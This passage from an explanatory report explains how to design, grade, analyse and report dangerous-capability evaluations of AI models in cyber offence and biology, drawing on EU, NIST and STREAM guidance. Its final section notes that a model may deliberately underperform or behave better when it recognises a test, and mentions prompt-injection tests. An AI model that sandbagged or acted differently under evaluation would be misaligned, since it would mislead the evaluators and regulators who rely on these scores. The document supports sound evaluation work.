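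p(attack succeeds) = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

If the model raises the weak step's chance of success to 50%, the attack succeeds about 26% of the time, ten times as often. If it makes one of the other steps certain, the figure rises only to 3.2%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, calls such weak steps bottlenecks in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) and recommends working with specialists to find them. Testers without a threat model tend to choose the tasks that are easiest to write. They might fill a suite with tasks that involve writing fraudulent emails, which would test the first step, where these criminals hardly need help.

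### Defining the ability and choosing the tasks

"Hacking skill" is too vague to measure. The Network asks for a precise definition of what the test covers and leaves out. For the weak step, the developer might write: "Starting from one ordinary account in an unfamiliar network of 30 computers, gain control of a named server without human help, using no more than $500 of computing." This definition excludes hiding from the hospital's security staff, so a high score would not show that the model can do that.

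The definition helps ensure construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Evaluators should also score the parts of an ability separately. If a model answers 180 of 200 questions about networks correctly but completes only 2 of 20 break-ins, its pooled score is 83%, and a reader who saw only that number would think the model was good at break-ins.

The developer can then build the suite in layers, from cheap tests to expensive ones:

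| Layer | Task | Size | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening questions | The model answers questions about networks and software flaws | 300 questions | The model is no more capable than an older one already judged safe |
| Short agent tasks | The model finds and exploits one flaw in a small program | 40 tasks | The model lacks a skill that the attack needs |
| Long agent tasks | The model works its way across a simulated company network for hours | 12 networks | The model cannot carry out the attack alone |
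| Study with people | Volunteers with ordinary IT skills attempt a network with or without the model | 300 people | The model gives such people little help |

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar progression. Developers first compare a new model with one they have already assessed, then test it on the bottlenecks in an attack, and finally simulate large parts of that attack. A model moves to the next, more resource-intensive layer only if the previous one cannot rule out a dangerous capability, although the Forum says developers often mix the layers in practice.

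Screening questions reveal very little about the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI has announced that Astra can attack well-protected systems, and any comparable model will answer most textbook questions correctly, so a high score is only a reason to continue testing. The questions are still useful for smaller models, which may score low enough to make the long tasks unnecessary.

Evaluators who use existing tasks should read a sample of them before trusting that the title describes them accurately. The Network also tells evaluators to check whether the difficulty suits the models they are testing, whether the tasks are varied enough, and whether the answers might have appeared in the models' training data. Forty variations on the same five programs test little more than five tasks would, because a model that has learned to solve one variation can solve the others based on that program in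 the same way.

Evaluators who write their own tasks should have someone other than the author solve each one. If faults make 6 of the 40 short tasks impossible, even a perfect model scores only 85%. No model could then reach a 90% threshold, however dangerous it was.

### Setting the grading

Break-ins are fairly easy to grade, because a program can check whether the model has found a secret string of characters on the target server. The check doesn't show how the model got the string. The model may have found it in a setup file that a tester forgot to delete, or looked up a published solution. The Network recommends isolating the test environment, cutting off internet access where it isn't essential, and searching the logs for cheating.

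Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, because real attackers have it. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the American standards institute considers internet access a particularly consequential choice. A reasonable compromise is to give the model a local library of software manuals, which it would have in a real attack, but no access to the solutions.

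Long tasks also need partial credit. If a model scores only by reaching the final server, one that fails at the last of ten stages gets the same zero as one that never leaves the first computer. But the developer of the model that reached the last stage has far less time to prepare before a successor model completes the task.

Some answers, such as a written plan of attack, have no single correct version. Evaluators often use a second language model to grade these against a list of criteria. Suppose this judge accepts 90% of good answers but also 10% of bad ones. If half the answers are good, the two errors cancel out and the reported score is 50%. If only 5% are good, the reported score is

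0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

which is nearly three times the truth. The Network therefore wants evaluators to compare a judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. That sample should include plenty of weak answers, since a judge that looks accurate on a strong model can be badly wrong about a weak one.

### Bringing out the model's best performance

As with GPT-3, a low score may come from weak elicitation rather than a weak model. Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to match the tools the model is expected to have in real products. If the four criminals could spend $5,000 on computing and download ready-made software for running AI agents, a test with $50 and a bare command line is too weak.

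The number of attempts alone can transform a result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each task on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. If the evaluators count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, then with k attempts the expected score is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 65% with ten attempts, 72% with twelve and over 99% with fifty. In a comparison of eight companies' models from 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI reported results with twelve attempts for GPT-5's hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind used between 10 and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison lists no elicitation methods for the other companies' models, except Anthropic's.

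Refusals can also hide a model's ability, so under Appendix 3 evaluation teams should have adequate access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The teams should also get enough time and engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the score.

Too much prompt tuning can make a model's score too high. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on the same 33 questions, and the model's true score with every prompt is 60%. Some prompts will score higher than others by chance, and the best of the 20 could come out as much as 16 points too high. Evaluators can avoid this error by tuning the prompts on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. The Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

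As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 110 questions, the final score would rest on at most 33. To report on 300 questions, evaluators would need a benchmark of at least 1,000. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more than the percentage. With a large benchmark, it would make more sense to tune on 100 questions and keep the rest for the final test.

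### Identical conditions or best performance

Bringing out each model's best performance makes models harder to compare. Suppose models A and B attempt the 40 short tasks with the same prompt, tools and time limit, and A completes 40% while B completes 25%. B's developer then rewrites the prompt and connects its own agent software, and B completes 55%.

Anyone tracking progress across the industry has reason to prefer the first result, because the conditions were the same and nobody can attribute A's lead to more diligent testers. Somebody deciding whether to release B needs the 55% result, because a prompt that suits A may confuse B, and criminals will not limit themselves to the standard prompt.

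A model's best performance is harder to audit, because it depends on how hard the testers tried. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to try less hard, and nobody can prove that another week's work would not have raised the score. Requiring identical test conditions limits this freedom, but developers can then excuse a score that is too low by saying they followed the required conditions.

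According to the Network, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but whether they should also fix the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. This is sensible, and it fits the layers of the cyber suite. Screening questions are for comparing a new model with an older one, so the conditions should be identical. The agent tasks are for measuring what an attacker could achieve, so each model should get the tools that suit it.

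A regulator could ask for two scores on the agent tasks. Evaluators would first run every model under a standard protocol, then have a fixed budget, say ten working days and $20,000 of computing, to improve the result. The first score would allow comparison between models, and the second would give a closer estimate of the real danger. If a developer's score never improved on the standard run while its competitors' scores rose by 20 or 30 points, the developer would need to explain why.

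### Obtaining a baseline

A model's score needs a baseline, which is a comparison score from people who work under similar conditions. If the frontier model, at its best, crosses 5 of the 12 simulated networks and professional security testers cross 4 in the same time, the model is a serious attacker. If hobbyists cross 11, the networks are too easy for the model's score to be very informative. Giving professionals only two hours and no documentation would lower the baseline and make any model look impressive.

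Good human baselines are expensive, so evaluators often test too few people. If three out of five professionals cross a network, the estimated success rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. A developer could describe the same model as far below or far above human level, and both descriptions would be consistent with that interval.

In the study with people, all 300 volunteers would have ordinary IT skills and internet access. A random half would also have the model, and the other half would be the control group that supplies the baseline. If 20% succeed without the model and 35% with it, the study has roughly an 84% chance of detecting the difference. If the model only raises success to 25%, that chance is less than 20%. The developer should calculate these chances before recruiting anyone, because even a rise of five percentage points might matter if there are thousands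 of would-be attackers.

### How far to trust a score

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions the evaluators could have asked. For a proportion p of correct answers on n independent questions, the usual approximation to the 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that scores 60% on 33 questions has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, giving a range of 43% to 77%. On 300 questions, the margin is 5.5 points, giving a range of about 54% to 66%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

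Suppose the developer has set a threshold of 70%. A score of 60% on 300 questions shows that the model is below the threshold, at least for questions of this kind, but the same score on 33 questions does not. If the developer may declare a model below the threshold only when the whole interval is below 70%, the model can get at most 17 of 33 questions right (52%), or 193 of 300 (64%). As with the ranking tool, this rule rewards a developer for collecting more data.

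Comparisons between two models are less precise still. If both score around 60% on separate sets of 33 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 24 points. With 300 questions each, it is about 8. Evaluators can usually reduce this margin by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. The Code lets developers do less testing on a model that scores no higher than a safe reference model on light benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error", but the margin on a 33-question benchmark is too large to meet that condition.

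Repeating a test adds less information than testing on new networks. Suppose the frontier model attempts each of the 12 networks ten times, always crossing the same six and always failing on the others. Treating these as 120 independent results gives a margin of error of 9 percentage points. But the repeats add no information, because the model does the same thing each time, and the margin for networks in general is still about 28 points. The developer has to build more networks to reduce it. In AI 800-3, NIST applied a statistical model to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that it often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, but such a model cannot replace results from additional networks.

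Repeated attempts matter when a model succeeds only occasionally. If it fails all five attempts on one network, its true success rate there could still be as high as 45%. After 20 attempts without a success, that upper limit drops to 14%, which may still be too high if an attacker can keep trying.

### Deciding in advance what scores mean

Suppose the model crosses 3 of the 12 networks. One manager could accurately say that it fails three times out of four, and another that it has broken into three companies without help. If nobody wrote down a rule for judging the result beforehand, the manager with the nearer launch date may well decide how it is interpreted.

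The developer could commit to treating the model as capable of the attack if it crosses as few as two networks. A count suits the long tasks better than an average because an attacker can look for a victim that the model handles well. For the screening questions, the interval rule is enough. The developer should also decide what to do if the layers disagree, for instance if the model crosses no network alone but volunteers using it do much better. It would be reasonable to go by the more realistic test. The result should be settled before the company turns to the separate question of what it must do about its safeguards or release.

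Test results are harder to interpret when a model performs inconsistently. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models, with five runs of each task. It found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. Agents given the same task under the same conditions often produced different outcomes, and rewording an instruction could make them fail.

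Unreliability is a serious defect for a company that wants to use an agent. It is much less of an obstacle for criminals, who can run the agent again after it fails, except in attacks where a failed attempt alerts the victim. A test suite can therefore record whether each failure would have raised an alarm.

### What current guidance requires

Appendix 3 of the Code has the most legal weight. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer might demonstrate internal validity with large enough samples, repeated runs, measures to keep test questions out of the training data, and close reading of the logs. To show external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test, the developer might document how varied the simulated networks are and how they differ from a hospital's.

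Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Publishing a cyber suite would help attackers and spoil the test, so the Code accepts other evidence of reproducibility, including secure release of the materials to the AI Office. Testers need relevant qualifications, such as a PhD in the subject, a published evaluation method or three years' experience.

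Appendix 3 sets no minimum number of questions and no maximum margin of error. A developer with 33 questions could argue that its sample was "large enough", and the AI Office would have to explain why it was not. It would be easy to require developers to report the margin and to bar them from claiming that a model is below a threshold that lies within it. This would stop the worst abuse and still leave the choice of test open.

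The main US text is NIST AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft in January 2026. It covers defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith, the draft says evaluators should record the intended use of a measurement, state whether a benchmark measures the ability directly or only a proxy for it, and give confidence intervals or standard errors. Researchers at Princeton University praised its structure but wanted it to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft discusses the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

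The Network builds on that draft and writes for outside evaluators. Its advice on elicitation and data splits is the most practical of the three, but it applies only to existing automated tests. It does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents and studies with people, though it refers readers to other guidance on both and says that many of its practices apply to agents too.

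Of the four layers in the cyber suite, only the screening questions are clearly within the scope of the Network's guide. A regulator that told developers to follow the guide would get well-run question sets but learn least about the models that matter most. The Code covers all four layers, but in general terms. For now, a developer building the long tasks has to rely on its own specialists for most of the difficult choices.

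### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology offers the best public evidence on how far question scores can mislead. By 2025, frontier models were outperforming experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that tested whether novices could do much more in a laboratory with the help of such models.

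The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. They then assigned 77 participants to work with the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where they received no instruction except in safety.

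The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers registered this outcome before the trial, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

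Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without them.

The trial was too small because the work proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

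Other results in the trial favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main outcome because they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, but it is still a reason not to conclude that the models gave no help.

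Several things may explain the gap between results on the written tests and results in the laboratory. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Some of the work depends on seeing how it is done, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a picture to one, though people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

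The trial also shows why a baseline has to come from an experiment. Specialists had expected novices to find growing cells difficult, yet more than half managed it with only the internet. The specialists also overestimated how many people would complete the whole sequence, which hardly anyone did. A test suite based on their opinions would have misidentified the bottleneck.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results do not show that today's models are safe. Later models make fewer mistakes, and people have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial made some parts of the job easier than they would be for real attackers, because it provided participants with a laboratory and materials that attackers would have to find for themselves.

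The result also does not carry over directly to cyber offence, because a novice in a laboratory has to do the work by hand, whereas an AI agent can type the commands itself. Question scores may therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice with poor laboratory skills in biology, while in cyber offence even a study with people could understate what the model can do on its own. The cyber suite therefore needs both the long agent tasks and the volunteers.

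Trials like this are too slow to run before every release. This one took eight weeks in the laboratory, twice the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations, and the results came out six months later. Developers could instead share the cost of a large trial every year or so, give the same models a set of cheaper tests, and see which test best predicts how people perform. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft of American guidance on how to run such studies, is open for public comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027.

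## What a report must say about each test

The Code's Model Report must explain how the developer ran and scored each test, but the Code leaves the level of detail largely to the developer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a more exact standard, a checklist of what a developer should publish about each benchmark it uses to test for chemical and biological capabilities.

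### How STREAM works

Luca Righetti, one of the eight authors, had already written a checklist for such reports. The three lead authors expanded it separately and merged their drafts. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response. Four authors worked at METR or SecureBio, organisations that evaluate AI models. These four know first-hand what developers leave out, but they stand to gain if developers rely more on outside evaluators.

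The 28 criteria fall into six groups: three on the test's relevance to a threat, nine on how evaluators built and graded it, three on elicitation, three on the model's performance, five on the baseline and five on interpreting the results. At most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for answers graded by people and those for answers graded by a model.

Each criterion has a minimum and a full-credit level. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A developer scores 1 for the minimum plus all or most of the full-credit details, 0.5 for the minimum alone, and 0 otherwise. A developer that states the number of runs but gives no such measure scores 0. Only what appears in the model report counts, so a developer can't rely on a human baseline in somebody else's paper.

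The total score can mislead because a developer that meets every minimum and nothing more gets half marks, as does one that reports half the items perfectly and omits the rest. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

### A summary that would pass

Suppose a developer tests a small model on multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. This invented summary would meet all 15 criteria that apply to the test itself:

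| Text of the summary | Criterion it meets |
|---|---|
| The test measures advice on failed experiments, which a novice with a science degree would need to produce a known virus. Virologists consider such failures a major obstacle. The test does not measure manual skill. | Capability, threat model and limitations |
| Before testing, the team decided that an average whose whole 95% interval lay below 40% would rule the capability out, because biology students score about 48%. A higher score would lead to further tests. | Scores that rule a capability in or out |
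| A typical question: "Cell medium has turned yellow and cloudy overnight. Is the likeliest cause bacteria, too little carbon dioxide, too few cells or bright light?" The model answered "bacteria", which is correct. | Sample question and answer |
| The model answered all 200 questions in the test. | Number of questions |
| Each question has four options and one right answer, and all count equally. | Format and scoring |
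| Three virologists at Northfield University wrote the answer key. Two others checked it, and the team removed nine disputed questions before testing. | Origin and quality of the answer key |
| The team tested the released version and a copy without safeguards. | Model version |
| The released version had refusal training and a content filter, and refused 40 questions. The copy had neither and refused none, so the team had no safeguards to get round. | Safeguards during the test |
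| The copy gave one answer per question in each run. It could search 500 papers and reason for 30,000 tokens, at temperature 1 (a setting for randomness), without agent software or fine-tuning. The team tuned the prompt, printed below, on 60 other questions. | Elicitation |
| The copy averaged 31%, which reflects its usual performance, and reached 34% in its best run, which is closer to what a persistent user might get. | Main results, with reasons for choosing them |
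| The 95% interval for the average was 25% to 37%, from ten runs. | Uncertainty and number of runs |
| With safeguards, the average was 25% (19% to 31%). | Results under other conditions |
| Thirty final-year biology students took the test. They answered an advertisement at two universities, neither of which teaches much virology. | People in the baseline |
| They averaged 48% (43% to 53%), on the same measure as the model. Each answered 50 questions chosen at random, whereas the model answered all 200. | Human results and differences from the model's test |
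| They had five hours, the internet but no AI, and a bonus for high scores. They typically spent four minutes on a question. | Conditions for the baseline |

The other five criteria concern interpretation, and the developer can meet them once for the whole report. It must state its conclusion about the risk, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how performance may soon improve, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. Here the team might report that it had given the 40% rule to a government institute before testing, and had 15 days to consider the results. It might add that one member thought the questions were too narrow, so the head of safety ordered a further test.

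The rule in the example can only show that a model lacks the capability. Multiple-choice questions are easier than advising someone in a laboratory, so a low score is evidence that the capability is absent, but a high score is only a reason to continue testing, as with the screening questions in the cyber suite. Showing that a model has the capability requires a demanding, realistic test, and a low score on that test would be weak evidence of safety.

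A developer can avoid setting such a threshold and get full credit on that criterion by declaring that the test is not central to its safety assessment. It would still have to state what evidence could have changed its overall conclusion, though companies may now find even that harder. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. This is reasonable when the evidence is mixed, but it also gives a company more freedom to decide afterwards what a bad result means.

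STREAM grades how a test is reported, so a developer can get full marks for a poor test. The test could consist of ten trivial questions written by an employee with no biology training, as long as the report said so and described everything else accurately. A reader would then have enough information to dismiss the result. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. Version 1 of STREAM also doesn't fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies.

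### Withholding hazardous details

Some of the most useful details are also dangerous to publish. A sample question might name a pathogen and a way to modify it, and a full account of elicitation might teach people how to bypass a model's safeguards. STREAM lets the developer black out sensitive parts of the sample question as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The developer can give other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's attestation. Graders then treat the withheld details as if they had been published.

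An attestation is more valuable when it states a judgement that readers can hold the institute to, such as "We read the prompts and consider them at least as effective as those a skilled attacker would use." The statement "We received the prompts" confirms only that a file exists.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and its review is a good model even though it covers a different risk. METR published both its original review and an updated one. It had read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so readers know where they have to take its word.

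ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, likewise recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. STREAM's criteria include reporting the affiliations of question writers and graders, but it has no separate criterion for an evaluator's financial ties.

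### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before it existed.

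Two of the three assessors independently compared most tests with every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one did the initial assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three then discussed the scores and settled disagreements by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They then invited the companies' safety teams to object.

There were 23 criteria to check, counting alternative criteria together. At least one company met the minimum on 16 of them for at least one test, and on eight of those a company earned full credit. Reports on individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies could therefore have improved their reports a lot by copying one another.

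No company met the other seven criteria. None printed a sample question, described its elicitation fully or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

The companies also left out different information. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Reed and colleagues note that one of those comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test than the model did.

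### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks for solutions to problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. Its o3 model scored 59%, the same as its older o1 model, so a reader might have concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct option. In its tests with this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, where better models no longer score higher.

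Suppose each question contains five statements, and a model gets the point only if it judges all five correctly. If its judgements are independent, a model that judges 85% of statements correctly would score 0.85^5, or 44%, and one that judges 81% correctly would score 0.81^5, or 35%. The harder format turns a four-point difference in accuracy into a nine-point difference in score, so it can reveal progress that the easier format misses, but it can also make modest progress look large.

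OpenAI disclosed that the test was "single select multiple choice", and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole change. But OpenAI also needed to tell readers that this version was easier and might not distinguish strong models. It had given that kind of explanation for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had made harder by removing the answer options.

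### Reporting in 2026

Developers have since replaced all three models. McCaslin and colleagues planned to update STREAM but apparently had not published a second version by December 2026. Nobody seems to have scored the year's system cards (developers' public reports on their models) against every STREAM criterion. The best overview is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June.

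The leading companies have improved on several weak points from 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives the number of questions in several biological tests, with baselines from 12 and 19 people with PhDs. Anthropic tested versions of Claude Opus 4.7 without trained refusals and described the weaknesses its expert testers found. Meta explained that it ran sensitive tests without external tools, so the results are a lower bound. Google DeepMind also describes its methods, but some details for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from a separate report on an earlier model and would not count under STREAM.

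xAI described its tests more briefly and used only the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which also includes images. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed reporting format for general-purpose models, would make developers state whether each result involved text, images or both. Z.ai gave no details of biological tests, and the Index found no mention of any for the DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral models it examined.

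The largest remaining gaps are in reporting which results would change a decision and who has checked the results. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel found that companies' safety thresholds are rarely quantitative and that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI is a partial exception on thresholds because, on the tests most relevant to its Critical level, it compared GPT-5.5's results with limits it had set beforehand.

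Later system cards include both better and riskier reporting practices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance against the amount of reasoning, which is more informative than a single score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its July model, Claude Opus 5, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can "ratchet", so that a series of small steps hides a large total increase, as would happen if OpenAI moved its 2021 baseline forward every year.

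Comparing scores across years is still difficult. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scores about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test when it runs without OpenAI's agent software, roughly ten points higher than o3's score. The public summary doesn't state the answer format, so readers have to consult the full technical report before they can compare the two figures.

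### Should regulators make the checklist compulsory?

The main argument for requiring the missing information is that it takes little effort to provide. A developer already knows how many questions it asked and how it prompted the model, and McCaslin and colleagues found that many criteria take only a few sentences to meet. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require only summaries, so a developer could comply without publishing any confidence intervals.

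However, ISED warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming or limit innovation. A company could earn a perfect score for describing an irrelevant test and then advertise that score as a safety rating. If regulators graded only benchmarks, they would also give companies a reason to run question sets instead of studies with people.

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by requiring a short core of information and not publishing a total score. The core would include the model version, the number and format of questions, the elicitation method, the confidence interval, a baseline, a sample question (redacted if necessary), and a threshold set before the test. Developers would meet the remaining criteria or explain why they had not. The regulator would receive the full report, and the public version would include attestations for anything withheld.

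The rules should also require dated corrections. OpenAI revised some health scores in its GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September 2026 because it had misconfigured the test, and recorded the change in a log. Anyone who had relied on the old figures could see what had changed.

Officials would disagree about some grades, because phrases such as "sufficient detail" leave room for judgement. Simple agreement can make grading look more reliable than it is. Suppose two officials each mark 90 of 100 items as satisfied and agree on 86. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is

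κ = (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The officials agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

The Future of Life Institute averages its experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. That works for an index, but a developer that receives an average of 0.75 on a legal requirement can't tell what it left out. The procedure that Reed and colleagues used suits a regulator better. Two officials grade separately and give reasons, a third helps settle disagreements, and the developer can respond before the decision. If the dispute is only about whether a description is detailed enough, the regulator should ask for the missing sentence before considering a penalty. If officials keep disagreeing about the same criterion, the regulator should rewrite it.

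## Why a fixed test suite loses validity

A well-designed, fully reported test can become less valid over time even if nobody changes it. Models improve until they all get top marks, test questions end up in training data, developers work on whatever the test measures, and models learn to recognise tests. Their effect depends on whether the test measures a dangerous capability or safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or scoring men and women fairly.

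| Cause | Test of dangerous capability | Test of safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: the best models all score near the maximum | The score cannot show that the next model is more dangerous | The score hides differences in rare failures |
| Contamination: test items enter the training data | The model looks more capable than it is | The model looks safer than it is |
| Optimising for the test | The developer may have a reason to keep the score low | The model looks safer than it is |
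| Evaluation awareness: the model can tell that it is in a test | The model looks less capable if it deliberately underperforms | The model may behave better than in real use, or worse if it thinks nothing is real |

### Saturation

Tests can now become too easy for the most capable models within months. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test released only six months earlier. It also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model.

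Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 benchmarks with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap between the best and fifth-best models becomes small relative to the statistical noise in their scores. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.84 (high saturation) on a test of 400 questions and about 0.41 (moderate saturation) on a test of 10,000. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

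That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though their ranking changed little. They also found that larger tests were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula.

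Regulators mostly need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a saturated test of dangerous capability can still show that it has. It cannot show how far beyond the threshold the next model has gone. For tests of safe behaviour, it helps to look at failure rates instead of success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate in tests of prompt injection, where somebody hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% between models. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. The card also records that OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

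### Contamination and optimising for the test

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include test questions and their answers. If a model has memorised a share c of the answers and would otherwise get a share p right, its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that would score 50% on unseen questions scores 60% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers. The higher score makes the model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures hacking ability, which wastes the developer's time and money, but safer than it is if the test measures whether it refuses dangerous requests.

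Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, increasingly reflected how much of the tested software the models had seen in training. Many of the tasks that models often failed also had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI worried that exposure to old software flaws had affected Astra's hacking results, so it built a new version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months.

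A developer can also optimise for a test without training its model on the answers. Suppose an authority publishes the 1,000 CVs it will use to check the ranking tool. The firm adjusts the tool until it treats men and women equally on those CVs. The firm may believe it has removed the bias, but the tool could still discriminate by sex when ranking other applicants.

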